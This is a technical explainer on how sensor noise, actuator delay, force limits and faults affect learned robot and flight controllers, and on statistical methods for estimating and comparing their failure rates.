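No unsafe run in any of the four systems came from a single noisy step. Most unsafe runs needed errors in more than 75% of steps in collision avoidance and formation flight, but in fewer than half of steps in Cart-Pole and the lander. This is consistent with how the balancing robot behaves: it recovers from a brief error but not from a persistent one.

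Other ways of searching for harmful errors can make a controller look much safer than it is. On Cart-Pole, Krish and colleagues compared their search with three existing attack methods in 50 trials. One method first caused a failure at 1.65% noise, close to the true minimum of 1.6%. The other two caused none until the noise reached 13.2% and 14.7%.

The guarantee has several limits. The Cart-Pole runs lasted at most 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds at the task's usual rate, so smaller errors might cause a failure over a longer run. The figures are also minima over only the starting states the researchers sampled. The method requires a fixed list of actions, because each action adds a branch to the tree. For formation flight, the researchers therefore trained a version of the controller with only 16 commands. When they applied the sensor errors that were worst for this version to the original controller,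 which has continuous commands, the aircraft came close to the 150-foot limit but never crossed it.

The collision-avoidance networks also learned by copying a table of recommended turns, so the figure of 0.63% may not apply to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In some encounters, these networks fail even with perfect sensors. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found such a case with the controlled aircraft flying at 950 to 1,000 feet per second. The least noise that causes a failure in these encounters is zero, but Krish and colleagues counted only starting states that were safe without noise.

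The smallest noise that can make a controller fail is a worst-case measure, so it doesn't directly show how often ordinary noise of that size causes failures. If the balancing robot's errors vary randomly between −9 and 9 degrees, it can fail only if several successive errors are all close to the limit and in the same direction. Conversely, many successful runs with random noise don't prove that a controller is safe against every error of that size. On a Cart-Pole model, *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) found that a designed sequence of errors pushed the system much further off course than randomly sampled ones did.

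### What ordinary noise does

Tests with ordinary noise also show that the pattern of the error matters. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, tested four learned Cart-Pole controllers with several kinds of error in their readings and averaged 25 runs for each setting. All four coped fairly well with independent random noise. A constant offset that began two steps into the run lowered the reward much more, even at smaller sizes. An error that lasted only two steps had no visible effect, even when it was very large. All four controllers struggled to keep the pole up when the error rose and fell in a regular wave.

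Two of the controllers had trained against a program that pushed the cart-pole to upset it, but they handled noisy readings no better than the others. Glossop reports average rewards rather than failure rates, and a controller sometimes scored better by failing quickly, so the results are better evidence about kinds of error than about how the controllers rank.

The noise typical of good sensors may make little difference. Dally (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, trained a controller for a simulated Cessna Citation jet with perfect sensors, then added the noise and bias measured on the real aircraft. The pitch and roll readings, for example, had a constant error of about 0.2 degrees. The controller's commands became slightly noisy, but the aircraft followed its planned path about as closely as before, even with vertical gusts. The test was a single two-minute simulated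 flight, so it can't rule out rare failures.

*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) tested a walking robot's policy with more missing and false depth measurements than it was trained with. Its success rate did not drop and sometimes rose slightly, which the researchers attribute to more cautious movement where the map was uncertain. With one front camera switched off, the policy still managed most terrain but struggled to climb high obstacles. Losing a camera can remove the view the robot needs, whereas scattered gaps leave some information about every part of the scene.

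On physical robots, it is hard to tell how many failures sensor errors cause. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a robot hand assembled objects using estimates of the objects' positions and angles. In simulation, its policies tolerated larger errors than the 1 centimetre and 5 degrees they had trained with. In the real world, 18 of 60 trials failed. The researchers could easily identify when the tracker had lost the object, but they couldn't determine whether smaller tracking errors had contributed to the other failures.

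### Training with noisy readings

The most obvious remedy is to add noise to the sensor readings during training. This made HuB's policy steadier, but when Glossop trained Cart-Pole controllers with noisy readings, their reward fell to almost nothing. The training methods may explain the difference. HuB first trained a teacher with accurate information from the simulator, and the final policy then learned from the teacher's actions while receiving noisy readings. Glossop's controllers had to discover the right actions from noisy readings by trial and error.

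HuB also made its noise more realistic. It added a slowly varying error to the robot's estimated orientation and recalculated all the inputs that depend on orientation, such as the direction of gravity, instead of adding an independent error to every input.

Training with the wrong kind of noise can leave a controller unprotected. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained simulated robot arms on human demonstrations with random noise in the object's position. The policies learned to rely less on the reading and more on the position of the arm, because the demonstrators had steered the arm towards the object. The weight that a policy gave to the reading was close to

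α = V / (V + s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and V is the variance of the error when the policy infers the object's position from the arm. In one task, s was 12 millimetres and the square root of V was about 6.5 millimetres, so α was 0.23. When the reading changed by 10 millimetres and the arm stayed in place, the policy's implied estimate of the object's position moved by only 2.3 millimetres. The formula predicted ten further measurements of α with an average error of 0.025.

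Much of this protection disappeared when the policies controlled the arm. If every reading is 10 millimetres off, the policy steers the arm towards the wrong place, and the arm's position then appears to confirm the wrong reading. All 15 policies that passed Malili's checks followed a constant offset more closely than α predicted, and eight followed it fully. Policies that gave the reading less weight tended to succeed less often.

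The balancing robot shows a similar trade-off. Training that minimises its wobble under random noise would favour a weak correction of about k = 0.2. With random errors of 0.1 degrees, this reduces the standard deviation of the lean from 0.07 to 0.05 degrees. But a constant error of 0.1 degrees shifts the resting lean by 0.20 degrees instead of 0.12, and after a shove the lean shrinks by only 10% a step.

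Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, encountered this problem on a physical G1 learning a 43-second dance. The robot estimated its position in the room from its own movements, and the estimate drifted. A policy trained with ordinary random noise still relied on this estimate, so the robot moved sideways to correct errors that did not exist, and fell. Shehata then trained a version with drift and constant offsets in the readings, which taught the policy to rely less on the estimated position. Its reward in simulation fell from 40.3 to 35.4, but on the hardware it produced the first sustained dance without a safety rope. The comparison involved only one robot and one dance, but it shows that a policy can score lower in simulation yet perform better on a real robot.

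### Preparing for the worst errors

Training with random errors doesn't necessarily protect against the most harmful ones. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) trained simulated connected vehicles with random sensor faults. A second program then learned to choose faults to suit each traffic situation, such as making another vehicle appear further ahead and faster than it was. The vehicles remained vulnerable to these faults.

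Training directly on the worst errors can prevent a controller from learning at all. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues exposed the Hopper controller to harmful errors for half of its training, its return without errors fell from 3,168 to 174. In the earlier *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues increased the frequency of harmful disturbances gradually. Their results still varied so much that they trained 15 controllers of each type and reported only the best. They also left out their results for errors in the observations.

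Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore developed the state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each true state s, they define a set B(s) of possible sensor readings. The policy receives the most harmful reading in this set, while the machine still moves from its true state. The formulation covers natural sensor errors as well as attacks. But *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), a follow-up study, stresses that the formulation does not cover changes to the machine itself, such as a heavier load.

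Under these conditions there may be no single policy that is best in every state, and a policy that chooses partly at random can beat every predictable one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did, however, prove a limit on the harm:

loss in value ≤ C × D

D is the largest difference that a permitted error can make to the probabilities of the policy's actions, and C depends on the rewards and the discount factor γ:

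C = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × largest reward per step

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is about 19,800, but the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. The limit is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.005. It is too loose to guarantee safety in most cases, but it suggests that training should change how sharply the policy reacts to small errors.

For each visited state, the method looks for the permitted sensor reading that would change the policy's action most, and penalises the size of that change. In one version, trained with PPO, this raised the return under the most harmful errors found from 734 to 1,403 for Hopper, from 914 to 2,468 for Walker2d, and from 884 to 6,074 for Humanoid. Returns without errors also rose for all three. With another training algorithm, DDPG, Hopper's return without errors fell slightly, from 3,302 to 3,068. The protection is only partial,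 since the most harmful errors found still reduced the return of the Hopper trained with PPO and the penalty by more than half.

### Filters and memory

Glossop recommends adding state estimation, which estimates the true state from imperfect readings before the policy chooses an action. A common kind of filter predicts the state from the previous estimate and command, then adjusts the prediction towards the new reading. If the balancing robot's filter gives 80% of the weight to the prediction and 20% to the reading, random errors of 0.1 degrees produce a standard deviation of about 0.05 degrees in the lean, down from 0.07. A constant error of 0.1 degrees still shifts the resting lean by 0.20 degrees, as it did with the weaker correction. The filter also reacts late to a shove, because its prediction does not include one.

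An estimator can be more accurate if it identifies unreliable readings and gives them less weight. *TRACE* (2026), a learned estimator for legged robots, estimates the robot's movement partly from its legs, but a leg's readings are misleading when its foot is in the air. Training reduced the average weight on feet in the air from 0.045 to 0.006, which reduced the bias in estimated speed and the drift in estimated position.

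Memory helps in two ways. Averaging four independent readings halves the random noise, so by Malili's formula, noise of 12 millimetres would act like 6 and α would rise from 0.23 to 0.54. The policy could then trust its readings more. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant error, but a memory of past commands can reveal one. If the balancing robot's readings y have a constant bias, the bias cancels when the robot subtracts one reading from the next, so it can calculate its true lean:

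x(t) = 10 × (y(t+1) − y(t) − u(t))

In the first example, the robot rested at −0.12 degrees while its sensor kept reading −0.02 and its controller kept commanding 0.012. The formula gives the true lean, 10 × (0 − 0.012) = −0.12, because a robot that has to keep pushing to stay still must be leaning.

The factor of 10 also multiplies random errors. If each reading has an independent error of 0.1 degrees, a single estimate is typically wrong by 1.4 degrees, so the robot has to combine many readings. It also needs an accurate model of itself. If a heavier load makes the lean grow by 20% a step instead of 10%, the correct factor is 5, and the old formula gives an estimate twice the true lean.

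## What do noise, delay and limits in the actuators do?

A policy can choose the right command and still produce a faulty action, because real motors don't carry out commands exactly. Their force varies slightly from one command to the next, arrives late, and has a maximum that drops as parts wear or the battery runs down. These deviations also interfere with the balancing robot's check for a biased tilt sensor, which compares the sensor's readings with past commands and works only if the motors carry out those commands exactly.

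### Noise, wear and lost power

Motor errors disturb the balancing robot more than sensor errors do, because they affect its state in full. Random motor errors of 0.1 degrees make the lean vary by about 0.12 degrees, compared with 0.07 degrees for random sensor errors of the same size. A constant motor error of 0.1 degrees shifts the resting lean by 0.2 degrees, compared with 0.12 degrees for a constant sensor error of the same size.

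Worn gears have play, so a small command may produce no movement. Suppose the robot's motors don't respond to any command smaller than 0.3. The policy sends such commands whenever the lean is under 0.5 degrees, so the robot never settles, though it doesn't fall. Its lean grows to about 0.5 degrees, drops by half, and starts growing again.

Partial loss of power weakens every command. At half power, the loop factor is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, so a small lean still shrinks by 20% a step. The policy keeps correcting the remaining lean, and this works as long as the motors deliver more than a sixth of their normal effect. Other machines tolerate less loss. Neumark (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, notes that ice or damaged control surfaces can make conventional automatic flight control unsafe, because engineers tuned it for an intact aircraft.

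### Delay

If each command takes effect one step late, the motors respond to the previous lean:

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) − 0.6 x(t−1)

The robot then corrects a lean that it has already partly removed, so it tips over to the other side. To find out whether the swings die down, engineers look for solutions in which the lean is multiplied by the same number z at every step. Here z must satisfy

z² − 1.1z + 0.6 = 0

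The two roots are complex, so the lean oscillates. Their size is √0.6, or about 0.77, so the swings shrink by 23% a step. With a delay of two steps, the equation becomes z³ − 1.1z² + 0.6 = 0. Its largest roots have a size of about 1.004, so the swings grow by 0.4% a step.

Growth this slow is easy to miss. If the robot starts at a lean of 1 degree, its swings stay just under 10 degrees for 500 steps, so it earns the full score of 500 even though it would fall soon afterwards.

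Gentler corrections tolerate longer delays. The table gives the values of k, in u = −kx, that keep the robot up.

| Delay | Range of k |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| One step | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Two steps | 0.1 to 0.59 |
| Three steps | 0.1 to 0.41 |

With a delay of ten steps or more, no value of k works. Delay can also undo a fix for another problem. The stronger correction of k = 1.2 kept the overloaded robot from falling, but the robot would fall with a delay of one step.

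A policy that stores its past commands can do better, because it can account for those that have yet to take effect. Suppose the delay is two steps, the lean is 1 degree and no earlier commands are pending. The policy predicts that the lean will have grown to 1.21 degrees by the time a new command takes effect, so it commands −0.6 × 1.21 = −0.726. From then on the lean halves at each step, as it did without the delay. The prediction requires an accurate model of the machine and of the delay.

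Javed and colleagues' joystick robot has a delay of 165 milliseconds. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so it advances about ten frames during the delay. To measure the delay, a program displayed a marker on the game screen indicating which action the robot should perform, then timed how long the matching signal took to appear on the joystick's wires, over 30 trials for each pair of actions. Besides the camera image, the robot's network receives a running average of its recent actions, which gives it some information about commands whose effects are not yet visible.

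### Limits on force

Until now, the balancing robot's motors could deliver any command. Suppose they can change the lean by at most 1 degree per step, a limit engineers call saturation. At a lean of 10 degrees, the uncontrolled lean grows by 1 degree per step, so the largest possible correction only just holds the robot at that angle. Beyond 10 degrees, no policy can bring it back, however well trained. If the motors weaken and can deliver only 0.5 degrees per step, the robot can't recover from a lean beyond 5 degrees.

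The robot can become unable to recover long before it falls. A lean of 6 degrees is well inside the 10-degree limit, but with the weakened motors, the robot will pass that limit 17 steps later even if the policy commands the largest correction at every step. A test with only small leans would miss the problem, since motors at half strength handle those well.

Delay and saturation make each other worse. With a delay of two steps, the lean grows by 21% before the first correction arrives, so even at full strength the robot must start correcting before the lean reaches 10/1.21 = 8.3 degrees.

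### Models of actions that go wrong

Researchers need a precise description of action errors before they can train or test a policy against them. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two models of these errors that later work has adopted. In both, an adversary chooses harmful actions, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's influence.

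- **Replaced actions:** with probability α, the machine executes the adversary's action instead of the policy's. This resembles a sudden push.
- **Perturbed actions:** the machine always executes a mixture, (1 − α) × the policy's action + α × the adversary's. This resembles a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

Suppose α = 0.1 and a balancing robot's motors can change its lean by at most 1 degree per step. At a lean of 1 degree, the policy commands −0.6 degrees, and the most harmful action is +1 degree. If the adversary replaces the commanded action with probability 0.1, the next lean is 2.1 degrees when it does and 0.5 degrees otherwise, for an average of 0.66 degrees. If it instead perturbs every action, the motors execute 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.44 degrees, and the next lean is always 0.66 degrees.

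Although the averages are equal, the risks differ. Under constant perturbation, a robot that starts upright settles at a lean of about 0.23 degrees and never falls. Under replacement, eight harmful actions in a row would take it from upright past 10 degrees. The chance of this in any given eight steps is one in 100 million, but a machine that makes many decisions a second will eventually run for 100 million steps.

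Tessler and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal deterministic policy against replaced actions, but that the best policy against perturbed actions may have to choose partly at random. In their simulations, training against action errors made policies more robust and also improved performance when there were no errors. But *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested the replaced-action version in some of its experiments and found that it lacked robustness.

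Searching for the most harmful errors can also show how much error a controller can tolerate. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) altered a simulated lunar lander's engine commands this way, within a fixed limit. The average reward fell from 2.21 to 0.74, where a reward below 1 meant that the lander had crashed or flown out of view. Landers trained with these errors scored 2.39 under them and 2.21 without them. Landers trained with errors spread more evenly over the engines scored only 1.74 without errors.

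Ordinary faults have no adversary behind them, so their probabilities matter more than the worst case. MOSAIC, the method in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses its fault model (the probabilities of what each command may actually do) to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure within a set number of steps:

1. Divide the possible starting states into boxes, each covering a range of values for every variable.
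2. Split each box until the network chooses the same action everywhere in it, or the pieces reach a minimum size.
3. Work out which boxes each possible outcome of that action can lead to, and repeat for the next step.
4. Calculate the highest probability of reaching a failure from each starting box. If the result is too high to be useful, divide the box further.

Suppose the balancing robot's motors fail to carry out a command with probability 0.2, and each failure increases the lean by 10%. From a lean of 8 degrees, the robot passes 10 degrees only if the first three commands all fail, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.8%. From 9.5 degrees, one failed command is enough, so the probability is 20%. From any lean below about 5.1 degrees, the robot can't pass 10 degrees within seven steps even if every command fails.

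MOSAIC's tests also covered seven steps. The networks controlled a pendulum and Cart-Pole, and each command had a 0.2 probability of being executed twice. For some of the pendulum's starting states, the calculated upper limit on the probability of failure was zero. Such a guarantee can stop holding one step later. The balancing robot, for example, can't fall within seven steps when it starts at 5 degrees, but it can in eight. Longer periods are difficult to analyse because the number of boxes grows, and the pendulum required about 160,000 before any refinement.

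The fault model also has to suit the machine. In MOSAIC's definition, a failed command leaves the state unchanged. That would be too optimistic for the balancing robot, which keeps falling when its motors do nothing.

### Why logs need the executed action

If a log records commands but not what the actuators did, an engineer can't use it to tell a bad decision from a good one that the machine failed to carry out. Suppose the balancing robot's log shows a lean of 4 degrees, a command of −2.4 and then a lean of 4.4 degrees. The earlier robot with the heavy load produced these numbers and calculated a growth factor of 1.7 from them. But a robot with the normal growth factor of 1.1 and a dead motor would produce them too, since 1.1 × 4 = 4.4. The loaded robot needs a stronger correction, but the other one needs its motor repaired.

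A record of the executed action, for example from a sensor that measures the motor's force, would show whether the motor failed. If the motor delivered −2.4, the machine has changed or something pushed it. If it delivered 0, the policy's command was correct but the motor failed. Engineers also need a record of the command, because the executed action alone would not show whether the policy or the motor caused the error.

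The difference also matters when engineers train a new policy on the log. If the motors can't deliver more than 1 degree per step, commands of −1 and −5 lead to the same next state. A network trained on commands alone may learn to treat large commands as harmless, and then fail on a robot with stronger motors. Safety functions can also change actions. For example, the joystick robot's reflex replaces the commanded position with the motor's current one.

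### Jerky commands and damaged hardware

A policy can damage a robot's actuators while earning full reward. Suppose the balancing robot's policy always commands the largest correction, 1 degree towards upright. From a lean of 0.1 degrees, the robot goes to −0.89, then 0.02, then −0.98. It never leans more than 1 degree and earns full reward, but its motors always run at full force and reverse at nearly every step.

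Learned policies tend to switch between extreme actions. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) tested several algorithms on a simple task in which the best action equalled the remaining distance to a target. The policies instead learned to switch between two extreme actions and oscillated around the target.

An earlier learned controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, followed the pilot's commands well in simulation. On the real drone, rapid oscillations in its motor commands overheated the motors or made the drone impossible to fly, and the extra power use shortened flights. Only a handful of the policies trained this way were fit to fly. Filters often smooth out such oscillations in conventional control, but they gave inconsistent results with the neural networks.

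Mysore and colleagues therefore changed the training. Their method subtracts two penalties from the quantity that training maximises:

J − λ₁ × |π(s) − π(s′)| − λ₂ × |π(s) − π(s̃)|

The first penalty compares the action in state s with the action in the next state s′, which discourages sudden changes over time. The second compares the action in s with the action in s̃, a slightly altered copy of s, which discourages strong reactions to small differences such as sensor noise. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

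The new controllers used almost 80% less power on the real drone than the earlier controller and were 96% smoother. Training also consistently produced policies that could fly. But smoothness can slow a controller down. On a simulated pendulum, one algorithm's oscillation score fell from 43.9 to 5.9, but its reward also dropped, from −153 to −173, because it took longer to reach the target. The penalties also don't limit how large a steady command can be. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) adds a penalty for commands far from a normal value, such as the thrust each rotor needs to hover.

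Jerky movement can also come from the motors' own controller instead of the policy. In the joystick robot, this built-in controller receives a target position and moves the motor towards it. With the manufacturer's settings, it reacted so strongly to the remaining distance that the motors jerked, and the joystick wore out. Javed and colleagues weakened this reaction and relied more on a term that adds up this distance over time. The movement became smoother, but when a motor could not reach its target quickly, the sum kept growing and the current rose until the motor shut down and needed a manual restart.

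The reflex solved this by briefly cutting a motor's torque when its current got too high. With the new settings and the reflex, the robot ran for weeks on one joystick without significant wear.

### Learned and classical controllers compared

*Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) compared four learned controllers with a classical one. The classical controller, LQI, calculates its commands from a mathematical model of the machine and reacts to the accumulated past error. The learned ones used DDPG, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG), PPO, and TD-MPC2, which plans ahead with a learned model. All five were designed to minimise the same combination of error and effort.

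One measure was the delay margin, the extra delay a controller tolerates before the machine becomes unstable. The table gives it in seconds for three simulated machines.

| Machine | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 1.70 | 1.61 | 1.58 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Two masses joined by a spring | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

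The classical controller tolerated the most delay on the reactor and the underwater vehicle, but the least on the masses and spring. It had by far the largest gain margin on all three machines. The gain margin is the factor by which the effect of every command can grow before the machine becomes unstable. For the balancing robot with k = 0.6 and no delay, it is 2.1/0.6 = 3.5. On the masses and spring, the gain margin was about 11 for the classical controller and between 1.2 and 1.4 for the learned ones, so actuators 40% stronger than expected would have destabilised all four learned controllers. The delay and gain margins both come from the theory of linear systems, so they are approximate for neural networks.

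With disturbances and sensor noise, the ranking of the controllers depended on the machine. On the masses and spring, the classical controller followed its target most closely, with a squared error of 6.5 against 7.5 to 9.0 for the others, but it used at least twice as much effort. On the underwater vehicle, the learned controllers were more accurate, with errors of 1.9 to 7.6 against 15.8 for the classical controller, but the total change in their commands was more than 11 times as large.

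In the hardest test, on the underwater vehicle, the researchers limited the rudder's angle and speed, added a lag that the controllers had not been designed or trained for, and later introduced a disturbance and sensor noise. The classical controller's oscillations kept growing. All four learned controllers stayed stable but overshot the target by 20% to 58%. TD3's delay margin fell to 0.11 seconds, less than the response time of the joystick robot.

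Agyei and colleagues attribute the classical controller's failure to windup, which also affected the joystick robot's motors. While the rudder is at its limit, the error persists and its accumulated sum grows, so the controller keeps pushing long after it should have reversed. Engineers normally add a rule that stops the sum from growing during saturation, but the classical controller in this test had none. The result therefore shows that the learned controllers worked without such a rule, but not that they would beat a classical controller that has one. The comparison also favoured learning because the researchers selected the best of five training runs for each algorithm, while the classical controller kept the same settings for every machine.

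They also tested all five on a Crazyflie, a quadrotor that weighs 27 grams. The learned controllers had trained in a simple simulation of vertical motion. The drone had to climb to 0.5 metres, climb to 1 metre, and then return to 0.5 metres. Every controller completed the sequence.

| Measure | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise time in simulation (seconds) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
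| Rise time on the real drone (seconds) | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Overshoot on the real drone | 30.0% | 28.7% | 21.7% | 24.4% | 22.9% |
| Time to settle on the real drone (seconds) | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Squared error on the real drone | 1.60 | 2.06 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Total change in commands on the real drone | 18.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

On the real drone, the classical controller responded fastest and had the smallest squared error, but it overshot the most and its commands changed more than twice as much as any other controller's. The learned controllers' rise times were two to four times as long as in simulation. Agyei and colleagues don't state how many flights these figures come from, so small differences, such as settling times of 3.5 and 3.6 seconds, may be due to chance.

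## How many tests does it take to know a failure rate?

All five controllers completed their flights on the Crazyflie drone, but a few successful flights are compatible with a high failure rate. Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent. The probability that n tests in a row succeed is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
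p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than the bound, all n tests would pass less than 5% of the time. When some tests fail, the bound is the highest failure rate that still gives a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer.

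| Tests | 3/n | Exact bound, no failures | Exact bound, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Robotics researchers usually run 20 to 40 physical trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. If a controller completes 20 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 14%.

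Confirming a low failure rate takes many tests. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95% confidence that the car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, its manufacturer would need to drive it about 300 million miles without a crash.

### Independent and representative tests

The test conditions matter more than the formula. Engineers often repeat a test from the same few starting positions. If the controller always does the same thing from the same start, 50 runs without a failure from five starts count as only five tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 45% instead of 6%.

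Starting conditions also need to be as common in the tests as they are in use. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, therefore define a learned controller's reliability relative to an operational profile, the distribution of starting states in use. They divide the starting states into groups and combine the results:

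failure rate = Σ (share of group i in use) × (failure rate in group i)

For example, the balancing robot might fail in 0.1% of episodes that start below 5 degrees and 20% of those that start above. If 1% of episodes start above 5 degrees, the overall failure rate is 0.3%. If 10% do, the same robot has an overall failure rate of 2.1%.

A bound also applies only to the version that engineers tested, so a retrained controller needs new tests. Uesato and colleagues measured 50 versions of a simulated humanoid's controller, saved at different points in training, and found that reliability did not rise steadily as training went on.

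### Comparing two controllers

Suppose controller A succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and controller B in 14 of 20, for eight failures in total. If the two were equally good, every way of distributing the eight failures over the 40 trials would be equally likely, and B would get six or more of them 12% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that A is better. If A had succeeded 19 times and B 13, there would still be eight failures, but equally good controllers would give B seven or more of them only 2% of the time.

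A common approximation for the number of trials each controller needs is

n ≈ 6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. It allows a 5% chance of declaring one controller better when they are equal, and a 20% chance of missing a real difference. Success rates of 56% and 92% require about 15 trials each, while 68% and 76% require almost 400. For failure rates of one in 1,000 and two in 1,000, the number exceeds 18,000.

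Researchers rarely know the gap between two controllers' failure rates in advance, so they may run some trials, check the result, and add more if it is unclear. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, which means finding a difference that doesn't exist. If the controllers are equally good, checking at five evenly spaced points raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that lets experimenters check the results after every trial. Before the trials begin, a program calculates which pairs of success counts would justify stopping at each check, keeping the total chance of a false alarm across all checks to 5%.

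Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and STEP would have shown which was better after 19 trials each. The trials used only five starting positions, ten times each, so the result may not hold for other positions. In another test, two general-purpose policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each. STEP did not show which was better, and the researchers calculated that a reliable answer would take about 500 trials each if these were the true rates.

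Partial scores can speed up a comparison because they distinguish a robot that nearly finishes from one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use them in a test called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets. The evidence that the new policy is better starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it is multiplied by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

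where scores lie between 0 and 1, and earlier trials determine the size of the bet, ξ. If the new policy is no better, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the test stops when it does. With ξ = 0.5, a full win multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and a full loss halves it, so eight wins in a row are enough.

On data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated runs, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials. But partial scores usually measure task progress rather than safety, so a robot that completes 90% of a task and then hits someone could still score well.

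### Searching for rare failures

Random tests reveal little about rare failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 random test episodes, at least as many as its training took, would have a 6.5% chance of missing every fall.

Their method uses a second network, the failure predictor, to estimate how likely the controller is to fail from a given start. The finished controller fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the predictor learns from records of earlier, weaker versions. Its inputs are the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise was added to the actions. The search then runs as follows:

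1. Draw many random starting conditions, 1,000 for a simulated car and 10,000 for the humanoid.
2. Pick the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
3. Run the finished controller from there. If it doesn't fail, return to step 1.

The predictor can rate thousands of starts without simulating them, so only step 3 takes much computation. The table shows the median expected number of episodes until the first failure across five controllers, with the range in brackets.

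| Choice of starts | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, the time to find a fall dropped from about 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The method assumes that weaker versions of the controller fail in ways related to the finished controller's failures. Only the ranking of the predicted probabilities needs to be accurate, so a predictor that overestimates the risk of every start tenfold still picks the same one. But if the finished controller fails in situations that its predecessors handled well, the predictor may steer the search away from them. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the number of tests needed compared with random testing alone.

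### From failures found to a failure rate

A search that favours dangerous starts finds failures far more often than they occur in use. Importance sampling corrects for this with the same kind of weight that can correct for concentrated training:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ W(x) × C
W(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here n is the number of tests, and C is 1 if a test fails and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of start x is p(x) in normal conditions and q(x) in the tests.

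For example, suppose 0.1% of the balancing robot's episodes start with a large lean, and it fails in 20% of these but never otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. A series of 1,000 random tests has an 82% chance of containing no failure at all. If engineers instead start half of the tests with a large lean, they can expect 100 failures among those 500. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

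100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002

which is the true rate. Chance variation in the number of failures gives this estimate a typical error of about 9.5%. Random testing would need roughly 555,000 episodes to be as precise.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. If f(x) is the probability of failure from start x, the average contribution of a test is

Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x) × f(x)

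The q(x) cancels, leaving the true failure rate. This works for any q that gives nonzero probability to every start from which the controller can fail in normal conditions.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the robot also fails in one of every 10,000 ordinary episodes, which raises its true failure rate to about 0.0003. The 500 tests with ordinary starts have a 95% chance of missing this problem, which leaves the estimate around 0.0002. Otherwise, they usually include one such failure, with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to 0.0022. The estimate is correct on average, but an engineer who runs the series once will probably get a figure that is a third too low. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) similarly warns that when a system has several kinds of failure, a search may miss the less likely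 ones.

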